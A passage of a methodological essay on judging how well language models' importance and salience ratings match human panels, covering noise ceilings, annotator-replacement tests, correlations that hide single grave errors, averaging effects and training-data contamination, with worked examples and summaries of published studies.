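To check the estimate, Cumlin needed items rated by two similar panels but knew of no public dataset that had them. Cumlin therefore randomly split the raters in each of four datasets into two halves, and repeated this ten times. If the method works, the square of ρ-Perfect, calculated from one half alone, should match the correlation between the halves.

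| Dataset | Items | ρ-Perfect squared | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC, speech quality | 4,974 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens, film ratings | 1,349 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS, speech quality | 20,100 | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP, emotional intensity of music | 60 | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The match is close except on SOMOS, where it became exact to three decimals when Cumlin split each clip's ratings evenly instead of splitting the raters. An older measure, the intraclass correlation, did much worse on MovieLens, where films have from 5 to 583 ratings. It was 0.898, while the correlation between the halves was 0.728.

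None of the four datasets contains importance ratings. The check also cannot detect errors that all raters share, because both halves come from the same exercise. If the instructions misled everyone in the same way, the mistake would appear in both halves and be counted as signal. Cumlin reports an average covariance of less than 10⁻¹⁸ between the errors in the two halves and takes this as evidence that raters' errors are independent. Estimates from real data are almost never so close to zero, so the figure probably reflects how the calculation was set up.

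A large enough panel can produce a usable average even when its members hardly agree, as in SOMOS. Halves with about nine ratings per clip correlated at 0.28, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies a correlation of only about 0.04 between two individual listeners. The mean of all 18 ratings has a reliability of about 0.44, so the highest correlation a model can reach with it is about 0.66.

### Comparing a model with an average, and people with each other

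A model can agree with the panel mean more closely than the raters agree with each other and still predict the panel less well than one more person would. Researchers often report the closer agreement as a sign that the model is at least as good as a person, but the comparison favors the model because the panel mean contains less noise than any one person's ratings. In the five-rater example, the raters correlate with each other at 0.30, while a sixth person from the same pool would correlate with the mean of the five at √(0.30 × 0.68), or 0.45. A model that correlates with the mean at between 0.30 and 0.45 would exceed the raters' agreement with each other but predict the panel less well than the sixth person.

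In *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rate 49,528 proverbs on whether each one gives guidance and on nine dimensions, such as whether it favours risk or caution. Two trained research assistants rated a random 500 of the proverbs on the same five-point scales. On every dimension, the model's ratings correlated more strongly with the assistants' average than the assistants' ratings did with each other. The researchers conclude that the model captures how people understand proverbs.

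A third assistant would probably have passed the same test. If two raters correlate at r, a third who is just as good should correlate with their average at r × √(2/(1 + r)), which is more than r unless r is 1. If r were 0.50, the third assistant would correlate with the average at 0.58.

The researchers could have made a fairer comparison without recruiting anyone else, by correlating the model with each assistant separately. If the assistants' ratings are equally spread out, the average of those two correlations is the model's correlation with their mean multiplied by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the assistants. If r is 0.50, a model that correlates at 0.55 with the mean would average 0.48 with the individual assistants. The model would score above the assistants' 0.50 in the published comparison and slightly below it in this one. Gemma may well score higher than the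 assistants in both, but the published comparison doesn't establish that.

A second result from the same study points the other way. For each of the nine dimensions, Lejarraga and colleagues averaged the ratings over proverbs, which removes most of the random error. On these averages, the two assistants' ratings correlated at 0.84 with each other, while the model's correlated at only 0.74 with the human ratings. (The assistants could see the model's explanation of each proverb when they gave these ratings. Without it, the figures were 0.80 and 0.69.) People thought the proverbs leaned towards hierarchy and self-interest, whereas the model rated them as neutral or mildly in favour of other people's interests. A correlation over nine points is very uncertain, so the gap could be chance. But we would expect this pattern if a low-noise target had raised the model's correlation on single proverbs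 while its ratings differed from people's in some consistent way.

### Experts and models on what a summary should include

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* avoids this mismatch by averaging correlations over pairs, both when it compares the experts with each other and when it compares the model with each expert. The experts rated each question once per type of document, with one example answer as a guide, and wrote a short reason for every rating. Three physicians rated the questions about trials, and five people with relevant training rated each of the other sets: meeting transcripts, related-work sections of computational linguistics papers, and discussion sections of astrophysics papers.

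The formulas above give the last two columns of the table. They are approximate here, since the study used rank correlations.

| Texts | Questions | Between experts | GPT-4o with one expert | Ceiling with one expert | GPT-4o, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Clinical trials | 21 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Related work | 14 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
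| Astrophysics | 13 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The paper concludes that models' ratings correlate only weakly to moderately with human ones. That seems too harsh for GPT-4o's stated ratings, given the highest correlation a model could reach. On all four kinds of text, GPT-4o agreed with an expert better than another expert did. On trials, its correlation was 0.56, while a perfect predictor of physicians' average opinion would have reached 0.68.

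The samples are too small to show that GPT-4o outperforms experts. For a single correlation of 0.67 over ten questions, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over five experts makes the figure steadier, but all five rated the same ten questions, and another ten might have given a very different result. Every set also has far fewer than the 50 items that Cumlin recommends for estimating a ceiling.

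The astrophysics row shows the problem most clearly, because GPT-4o exceeds its ceiling there, which is impossible for the true values. The correlation of 0.16 between experts is an average over ten pairs with a standard deviation of 0.44, so it could easily be too low. If the true figure were 0.25, the ceiling would be 0.50 and the anomaly would disappear. (The experts may also have had different interests, in which case some of their disagreement isn't noise at all.)

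The paper's other results fit its conclusion better. On average, the models' stated ratings correlated at 0.33 with the physicians' ratings, while the physicians' ratings correlated at 0.46 with each other. For meetings, the corresponding correlations were 0.45 and 0.60. For trials, the content of GPT-4o's summaries correlated at only 0.24 with the physicians' ratings, about a third of the highest correlation a model could reach, while a baseline that selected text at random reached 0.31. Noise in the physicians' ratings can explain only part of that shortfall.

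All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. But the ceilings don't depend on the model, so even a more capable one is unlikely to score much above 0.68 against a single physician on these questions. A higher score would be a reason to suspect chance or prior exposure to the ratings.

### Five points or two

The rating scale affects how well raters agree, and therefore how well a model can agree with them. In *Automatic Event Salience Identification*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) compiled a large collection of news articles with labels for salient events. To check the labels, they asked two annotators to rate about 300 events in ten articles from 1 to 5. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.29, but it rose to 0.67 when the researchers reduced the same ratings to two categories.

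Some of that rise comes from how kappa works. In its basic form, kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Merging the scale into two categories removes most of the small disagreements, because a 4 and a 5 usually end up in the same category.

Merging categories tends to lower correlation, because it discards the difference between a 4 and a 5 and, with it, some of the signal that raters share. If ratings follow a bell curve and are split into two categories at the middle, a correlation of 0.60 between two raters drops to 0.41. The highest correlation a model can reach with one rater then drops from 0.77 to 0.64. A two-point scale can therefore make a model look better on kappa and worse on correlation, even though no one's judgment has changed.

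For the same reason, the kappa of 0.29 does not imply a correlation ceiling. The kappa of 0.67 puts the ceiling against one annotator at roughly 0.82, because kappa on two categories equals the Pearson correlation when both annotators call the same share of events salient.

Liu and colleagues also compared each annotator with the collection's automatic labels, which count an event as salient if the word for it appears in the article's abstract. The kappas were 0.49 and 0.42. At least in these ten articles, the annotators agreed clearly more with each other than with the automatic labels.

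### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The ceiling alone doesn't show how a model compares with a person, which matters when deciding whether to hire another rater or use a model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test requires at least three people who have rated the same items, and the paper suggests 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets each person aside in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters.

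Suppose three people rate an event 7, 6 and 5, and the model rates it 6. If we set aside the first person, we compare that person's 7 and the model's 6 with the remaining ratings, 6 and 5. The square root of the average squared difference is 1.58 for the person and 0.71 for the model, so the model is closer. If we set aside the second person instead, that person and the model tie because both gave a 6, and a tie counts in favour of both.

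The results give, for each person, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

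The allowance lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace. Nearly every model in the study passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. With the suggested values, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of the ten datasets, given the right style of prompt. On a dataset of expert ratings of machine-written summaries, most models passed on relevance, the quality closest to importance, but failed on consistency and fluency.

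Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this test gives each item the mean of the panel's ratings, or the majority choice if the ratings are categories. On every item, such a model is at least as close to the remaining raters as the excluded person is. Like the comparison in the proverbs study, this test favors the average, but it is fairer because the model and the person have to predict the same target.

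The test has a serious weakness when raters agree poorly, because a program that gives every event the same rating, the overall average, would pass it given enough events. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and everyone uses the scale in the same way. Whenever the raters correlate with each other below 0.50, this program will be closer to the remaining raters than the excluded person is on more than half the events. With five raters who correlate at 0.30, it is closer on about 60% of them, because noise typically puts a rater's ratings further from the group's than the overall average is.

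Something similar happened with the summaries. The experts gave 5 out of 5 for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, also gave mostly high ratings, and it did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 87% of the consistency ratings. But its correlation with the experts across all four qualities was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that adjusts for such lopsided ratings, and ask researchers to report how well the human raters agree.

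Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, present a successor that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters and ordered scales. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human ratings for each.
2. Replace one of the three ratings with the model's.
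3. Calculate agreement with and without the replacement.
4. Repeat several hundred times.

The model passes if, in about 95% of the repetitions, the replacement lowers agreement by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by up to 0.06. The program that gives every event the same rating would fail. If human agreement is 0.30, the permitted drop is 0.07, but putting the program on a panel of three would lower agreement by about 0.15.

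In simulations with 200 items, models that were more accurate than the human raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing. On one image dataset, which had known correct answers, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

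Results depended heavily on the task. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but with the default prompt every model failed on a dataset about loneliness where human agreement was 0.90. A researcher would therefore need to run the test on importance ratings before using a model to produce them.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. They put human agreement on SOMOS at 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Cumlin's results imply. Passing the test there would show only that a model could replace one very noisy listener. The model's correlation with the average of all 18 ratings would be much more informative.

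### Errors that raters and models share

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the human raters, because their definition of the signal includes everything the raters have in common, whether or not it relates to importance.

Suppose that for the five raters from earlier, who correlate at 0.30, importance accounts for 20% of the variance in each person's ratings, a shared error for 10%, and noise for the remaining 70%. The shared error might arise because everyone gives higher ratings to events with gloomy descriptions, even though gloom is unrelated to importance. The raters still correlate at 0.30 and the ceiling is still 0.83, so we can't detect the shared error from the ratings alone. The table compares four ways of rating the events.

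| Ratings follow | Correlation with the panel mean | Correlation with importance |
|---|---|---|
| Importance and gloom, as the raters' shared signal does | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Importance alone | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Gloom alone | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| A sixth rater's judgment | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model that follows gloom alone has no information about importance, but it predicts the panel slightly better than a sixth rater would. It also correlates with each rater at 0.32, compared with 0.30 between raters. With enough events, and if it used the scale as people do, it should pass both replacement tests. Omar and colleagues simulated a bias that the model and the raters shared, and worse models still passed less than 5% of the time. A shared bias therefore doesn't always let a worse model pass, but one as large as this would.

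The model that follows importance alone makes no mistakes, yet its correlation with the panel, 0.67, is well below the ceiling. A researcher who corrected that figure for noise would get 0.82 and wrongly conclude that the model could improve. Recruiting more raters wouldn't prevent this error, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Even with an unlimited panel of similar raters, the model's correlation would be 0.82.

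## High overall agreement with serious errors on single events

Even if a panel's ratings had no noise and no shared errors, a model could correlate highly with them and still be badly wrong about one event, because a correlation summarizes agreement across the whole set. This matters because people often rely on importance ratings one event at a time. A chatbot that orders a user's restaurant preferences perfectly but gives a penicillin allergy the lowest rating could still do well in a test.

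### Two misses among a hundred matches

In an invented example, a human panel and a model each rate the importance of 102 events from 1 to 5. They agree exactly on 100 events, 20 at each point of the scale. The panel rates the other two events 5 and the model rates them 1, yet the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.92.

By comparison, another model makes many small errors on the same events. It swaps the ratings within 16 pairs of events rated one point apart, so that a 4 becomes a 5 and a 5 becomes a 4.

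| The model's errors | Correlation | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events, by four points each | 0.92 | 98% | 0.08 |
| 32 events, by one point each | 0.92 | 69% | 0.31 |

The correlations are the same because errors affect them through their squares. When two sets of ratings have the same average and the same spread,

r = 1 − D/(2Q),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets and Q is the sum of the panel's squared differences from its own average. Here Q is 208. Two errors of four points and 32 errors of one point both make D equal to 32, so r is 1 − 32/416, or 0.92. (The two large errors also lower the model's average slightly, which changes only the third decimal.) Mean absolute error is no help, since it makes the model with the two terrible misses look four times better than the other.

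With 1,000 matching events instead of 100, the correlation rises to 0.99, which makes the two misses even harder to see. The correlation also depends on the mix of events. If the 100 matching events were all trivial, with 50 rated 1 and 50 rated 2, the two misses would lower the correlation to 0.61, because those two events would account for nearly half of the variation in the panel's ratings. A test set that covers the whole scale evenly is sensible for other reasons, but it makes the correlation less sensitive to a few missed emergencies.

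### Telling grave events from trivial ones

A model can also have a high correlation with human raters by making one easy distinction. In another invented test, half of the events are trivial and half are grave. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel's ratings and the model's both average 2 for the trivial events and 6 for the grave ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model's ratings are unrelated to the panel's within each group, but the correlation over all events is 0.80.

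The overall average is 4, and each group's average is 2 points away from it, so the variance between groups is 4. The variance within groups adds 1, for a total of 5. The panel's and the model's ratings share only the difference between groups, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80, even though the model's ratings are no help in ranking events within a group. If the correlation within groups were w, the overall correlation would be (4 + w)/5, so a within-group correlation of 0.50 would raise it only to 0.90.

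This may be good enough for a filter that only has to remove trivia. But the first model would not help an editor choose one of five serious stories, because its top choice would match the panel's about one time in five, as often as a random pick would.

A low correlation within a group may also reflect noise in the human ratings, so Cumlin estimates the highest achievable correlation separately for each group. The example is DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. It was tested on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from Cumlin's figures.

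| Clips | Correlation | Ceiling | Expected if errors were the same size everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.91 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.58 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.40 |

The overall correlation of 0.873 does not show that the program's correlation fell to 0.392 on clips with bursty distortions. The ceiling for those clips is also lower, but still far above 0.392, and Cumlin concludes that a better model and more reliable ratings would both improve the result. For clean clips, Cumlin attributes part of the drop to the lower ceiling and suggests that the program may also have room to improve.

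Another possible explanation, which also applies to importance, is that clips in a narrow group may differ so little in quality that errors of ordinary size scramble their order. If raters' noise is the same in every group, the ceilings imply that the variance of the shared signal among the bursty clips is about a tenth of its variance in the full set. A program whose errors were as large on those clips as on the others would then have a correlation of about 0.40 on them, almost exactly what DNSMOS Pro achieved.

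So the program's errors may be too large for fine distinctions, and it may have no special trouble with bursts. If raters disagree more about bursty clips than about others, however, it does have some special trouble. Similarly, a model that rates importance could rank grave events badly even if its errors on them are no larger than on anything else.

### Averages that cancel errors

Averaging can raise a correlation without improving any single rating. In a hypothetical example, a model rates 100 news events a month on a scale from 0 to 100. The panel's monthly averages have a standard deviation of 5, and its ratings within a month have a standard deviation of 15. The model's rating of each event is the panel's rating plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 20.

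For single events, the variance of the panel's ratings is 25 + 225, or 250, and the variance of the errors is 400, so the correlation is √(250/650), or 0.62. Averaging 100 events reduces the typical error from 20 points to 2, and the correlation between monthly averages rises to √(25/29), or 0.93. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the single ratings are still off by more than 20 points.

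The figure of 0.93 is the right one to use for studying whether the news became more important over the year, but not for evaluating a program that decides whether to wake someone up.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports the same pattern in ratings of chatbot behaviour. Each of 25 chatbots answered 20 prompts five times. Human raters and a group of three language models then rated the same 300 of these answers on five qualities. For single answers, the correlation between the human and language-model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (refusing or adding cautions). Averaging each chatbot's ratings over its roughly 12 answers raised those correlations to 0.38 and 0.78.

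For boldness, for example, the chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.57, but on single answers the intraclass correlation, a related measure of agreement, was only 0.16. A developer who saw only the first figure might be misled into letting language models flag overly bold answers.

Part of the poor agreement on single answers comes from unreliable human ratings. The reliability of the average human rating of one answer was about 0.20 for deference and 0.43 for guardedness, which limits the agreement a language model could reach to roughly 0.45 and 0.66. The language models were close to this limit on guardedness but far below it on deference. Contreras also chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of the language models' scores, and notes that this raises the agreement figures.

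If a model underrates every event in a poor country, the country's average will be too low no matter how many events it includes.

### Single questions about clinical trials

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* gives ratings for six of its 21 questions about clinical trials. The last column shows how fully the models' summaries answered each question, converted to the same 1-to-5 scale.

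| Question about the trial | Physicians | Models' stated ratings | Models' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Main intervention | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Results compared between groups | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Significant statistical results | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| How participants were selected and divided | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Implications and recommendations | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

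The stated ratings correlate with the physicians' at 0.85 over these six questions. The six were chosen as illustrations for the paper, so this is not an estimate for all 21. Yet the stated rating for implications is 1.6 points higher than the physicians'. Two of the three physicians thought readers should draw their own conclusions about what a trial implies.

The summaries depart much further from the physicians' ratings. They covered a trial's implications as fully as its main outcome, and more fully than the comparison between its groups. A doctor reading such a summary could learn what the researchers recommend without seeing all the results behind the recommendation. The converted scores may exaggerate the problem, because they depend on how many of the claims in a full answer the summary keeps, and a long list of statistics is harder to fit into 200 words than a single recommendation.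 Even so, the physicians would presumably have dropped the recommendation first.

The three physicians disagreed about the implications, rating them 1, 3 and 2. All three gave a 5 to both the statistical results and the comparison between groups, so disagreement among them can't explain the summaries' low scores on those two.

### Misses where people agree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, grouped items by how much people agreed on them. In one test, five people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the human majority. The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha.

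| Pairs of sentences | Share of pairs | Agreement between people | Model's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Across all pairs, the model looks slightly better than a person, but only because of the pairs on which people disagreed, where matching the majority is easier than matching another individual. Elangovan and colleagues showed an extreme case of this using random labels. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin toss always agrees with one of them, though they don't agree with each other. A test with many contested items therefore makes any model look better than it is, even one that guesses.

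Elangovan and colleagues also argue that standard agreement measures suit human raters better than machines. Statisticians developed the measures to detect random errors, which change when someone repeats the work. Machines' errors tend to be systematic, so they recur.

The comparison in the top row is a little unfair to the model. These pairs were chosen because all five people agreed on them, which guarantees the people a figure of 1.00, and a sixth person would probably have scored lower too. Still, the model disagreed with all five people on 11% of these pairs, and on 20% of the corresponding pairs in a second, similar collection. When the miss rates are weighted by the share of pairs in each row, unanimous pairs account for about a third of all the model's misses in the first collection and nearly half in the second.

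One defense of overall agreement is that many single misses occur where people also disagree, so it makes little sense to blame the model for them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the best evidence for this defense. Three people and 13 models read 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and answered a yes-or-no question about each text. The researchers set aside one person at a time, called a text clear if the other two agreed about it and contested if they didn't, and checked how often the models agreed with the person set aside. In the seven studies where people were more consistent, the models agreed with that person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of contested ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

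The models still missed on 11% of the clear texts in the more consistent studies and 19% in the others. Some of those misses may be the fault of the person set aside. If pairs of people agree at a rate A on a yes-or-no question, the third person sides with an agreeing pair at a rate of (3A − 1)/(2A). Applied to the agreement rates published for the 14 studies, this formula gives averages of about 92% and 81%, so a person would have missed on about 8% and 19% of the clear texts. The models were slightly worse than that in the more consistent studies and about the same in the others.

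Disagreement among the three people can't explain all of the misses, because some occurred on texts where all three agreed. On those texts, two models picked at random gave different answers about 8% of the time. One answer in each such pair must contradict all three people, so at least 4% of the models' answers there were misses. The true rate could be higher, because the 8% doesn't include mistakes that all 13 models share.

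The study also found that unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement. For one question with poor agreement, the researchers rewrote the definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement for several recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64, but it fell for two small models. Researchers who find serious misses on importance should therefore check their instructions before blaming the model.

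The reply is weaker for importance ratings than for yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question has only one size of error, so these figures can't separate a slip from a disaster. If two people rate an event 5 and a third rates it 4, they disagree, but that does nothing to excuse a model that rates it 1. (Some events do have several defensible ratings, and a model that gives one of them has arguably made no error.)

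### What to report besides the overall correlation

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. For matters of perception, where people can reasonably differ, they propose binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, with zero meaning they are identical, so it can compare the distribution of a model's ratings with that of people's ratings. They also provide charts of the ratings behind the overall figure.

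Researchers should also report the correlation within each group of events that a user would have to choose between, such as medical memories or foreign news. They should include each group's ceiling and average error size, since a group with a narrow range of importance can have a low correlation without unusually large errors. They should choose the groups before seeing the results, because correlations in small groups vary a lot by chance. In a group of 30 events, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.79.

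Errors on the events that people rate highest are worth reporting separately, but selecting those events by their panel means biases the result. Some of the means are high partly because noise pushed the ratings up. With the five raters from earlier, whose panel mean has a reliability of 0.68, an event with a panel mean 3 points above average has an expected signal only about 2 points above average. A perfect predictor would seem to underrate it by about a point. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the raters to select the events and the other half to measure the errors.

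A test also needs enough grave events. If a model makes no serious misses on 20 of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 grave events without a serious miss. Few importance studies have that many, so the easiest improvement may be to print the model's ten worst errors in full, so that readers would notice one like the penicillin allergy whatever the correlation was.

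Weighting errors by the harm they do is the most direct way to compare models for a particular use. Suppose a program keeps every event that the model rates 4 or 5. Keeping an event that the panel rates 3 or lower wastes a little time and carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 10 for dropping an event the panel rates 4, and 100 for dropping one it rates 5. These penalties are invented.

The model with two large errors drops two events that the panel rates 5, for a total loss of 200. The model with 32 small errors swaps 16 pairs, which we assume are spread evenly, with four at each step of the scale. Only the swaps between 3 and 4 affect what the program keeps. Because of them, it drops four events rated 4 and keeps four rated 3, for a total loss of 44. The two models have the same correlation, but the first model's loss is more than four times the second's.

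The result depends on the penalty assigned to each kind of error, and people may disagree about those penalties as much as they disagree about importance. If the penalty for dropping an event rated 5 were less than 22, the model with two large errors would have the lower total. Researchers can leave the choice of penalties to readers by publishing the number of errors of each kind. A hospital and a newsroom can then apply their own penalties to the same results.

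## Models trained on the kind of human judgments they are tested against

A model can agree with a panel on every event, grave ones included, because it learned from the panel's ratings or from others like them. Researchers use the word contamination for the presence of such judgments in a model's training data. The influence can also run the other way, if the raters have seen the model's answers. That makes four routes to an agreement that doesn't come from two separate judgments:

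1. The training data included the test ratings themselves.
2. The training data included similar labels, such as headlines, summaries or people's choices between two answers.
3. The training labels came from the same sort of people as the panel.
4. The raters saw or used the model's output.

### Two witnesses, one of whom repeats the other

Suppose a getaway car was equally likely to be red or blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was red. The odds that it was red are then 4 to 1. A second, equally reliable witness saw the car from another street and also says it was red. Two such witnesses are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so the odds rise to 16 to 1.

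If the second witness is only repeating what the first one told her, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because she would have agreed with him whatever the car's colour. Even the possibility that she is repeating him greatly weakens her evidence. If there is an even chance that she is, both say red with probability 0.8 × 0.9 when the car was red and 0.2 × 0.6 when it was blue, which gives odds of only 6 to 1.

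The panel is like the first witness and the model like the second. Their agreement would support both sets of ratings if the model had worked out its own from facts about the events, but if it learned them from the panel, the agreement adds no evidence beyond the panel's own ratings. This doesn't count against the model's ratings, but it leaves them no better supported than the panel's.

### A perfect match with a biased panel

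Witnesses who never talk to each other can also make the same mistake if they look through the same tinted window. In this invented example, the panel rates events from 1 to 9, and its ratings depend equally on how important an event is and how vivid it is. A model trained on such ratings has learned to score events on both. We assume for now that each event has a true importance, which the panel's ratings can differ from.

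| Event | True importance | Panel mean | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dam bursts above a town | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| A regulator lets banks hold smaller reserves | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| A film star's car catches fire | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A council renumbers its parking bays | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The model's correlation with the panel mean is 1, but its correlation with true importance is 0.71. Every column averages 5, so the model's ratings differ from the average by 4, 0, 0 and −4, and the true importance values differ from it by 2, 2, −2 and −2. The products of these differences add up to 16, and their squares add up to 32 for the model and 16 for importance, so the correlation is 16/√(32 × 16), or 0.71. The result is the same for any number of events when importance and an unrelated bias contribute equally to the ratings, because each then accounts for half of the variance and the square root of a half is 0.71.

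Choosing between models by their agreement with the panel would favour one that shares the panel's bias, as with the gloomy descriptions earlier. Testing on new events wouldn't reveal the problem, because the panel and the model would both overrate an event such as a tornado flattening an empty barn.

### Test ratings in the training data

If the training data included the test ratings, a high correlation may show only that the model can recall them.

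A model that had memorised a panel's means would also reproduce the noise in them, which offers a way to detect memorisation. The five raters from earlier correlate with one another at 0.30. A perfect predictor of such raters' opinions would correlate at 0.83 with both this panel's means and those of a second panel of five. A model that had memorised the first panel's means would correlate with them at 1.00, but with the second panel's at only 0.68. Researchers who withheld half of their raters' answers from publication could therefore look for memorisation by comparing the model's correlations with the published and unpublished halves.

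No published study appears to have tested whether models have memorised importance or salience ratings. The closest evidence concerns psychological questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each of 21 models five tasks on four widely used questionnaires, which measure personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

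| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the inventory's name and the item's number (similarity to the real wording) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's hidden keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No clear baseline |
| Say which trait an item measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
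| Give the score for each possible answer (mean error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that produces a requested score (mean error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that the popular inventories show strong contamination. The evidence that the average model memorised the wording is much weaker than this conclusion suggests, because its attempts to write out the items were no closer to the real wording than a general description of the trait was. On a 44-item personality inventory, however, GPT-5's attempts scored 0.67 for similarity to the real wording, against 0.32 for the description, and it supplied 84% of the hidden keywords.

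The models could have earned their high scores on the other tasks without memorizing anything. Anyone who understands the word "talkative" can tell that it concerns extraversion and which answer makes a person look more extraverted, so random guessing is too low a baseline for detecting memorization. The study also tested only whether the models knew the questions and scoring rules. It left open whether they knew how people had answered, which is the knowledge that would inflate the correlation for importance ratings.

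### Headlines, summaries and other similar labels

A model can learn what people consider important without seeing an importance rating. It can learn this from headlines, abstracts and the lists of highlights on some news sites, because writers choose what to include in them. Developers also ask people which of two answers is better and train models towards the preferred one. Someone comparing two summaries will tend to prefer the one that covers what she thinks matters. The training and test judgments overlap most when researchers take test labels from headlines, abstracts or highlights. Liu and colleagues, for example, derived salience labels from abstracts.

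A high correlation then shows that the model has learned how authors, editors and raters select, at least for material like its training data. The best figures on how far this learning carries over to new material come from survey answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. They trained an open model on 170 of them and set the other 40 aside.

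Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, ran the released model on the studies used in training and on held-out studies, then compared its average answer to each question with the average human answer. The correlation was 0.905 on the training studies and 0.496 on the held-out ones, so the variance explained fell from 82% to 25%.

A second measure makes it less likely that the held-out studies were simply harder to predict. Ahn and colleagues also calculated how much of each person's departure from the average answer the models could explain. The trained model explained 7.57% of this variation on the training studies and 0.73% on the held-out ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training on any of the studies, explained 1.50% and 1.77%, so the held-out studies were no harder for it. This support is only indirect because the measure concerns individuals, not averages.

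Kolluri and colleagues also trained a second version of the model, using pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. Its correlation with the average human answers was 0.575 over all the studies and 0.568 on the held-out ones. Anyone comparing the two versions on the training studies would have picked the first, which did much better there, although the second did better on new studies.

A model trained on the kind of judgments it is tested against can still learn something general. Kolluri and colleagues report that on studies not used in training, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. Conde and colleagues describe a stronger case. Researchers had a model estimate the age at which people learn Spanish words, and at first its estimates matched people's less closely than people's matched each other's. After training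 on 2,000 human ratings, the model matched people about as closely as they matched each other, even for words outside the training set. Similar training added little in English, possibly because the model had already been trained on the English ratings.

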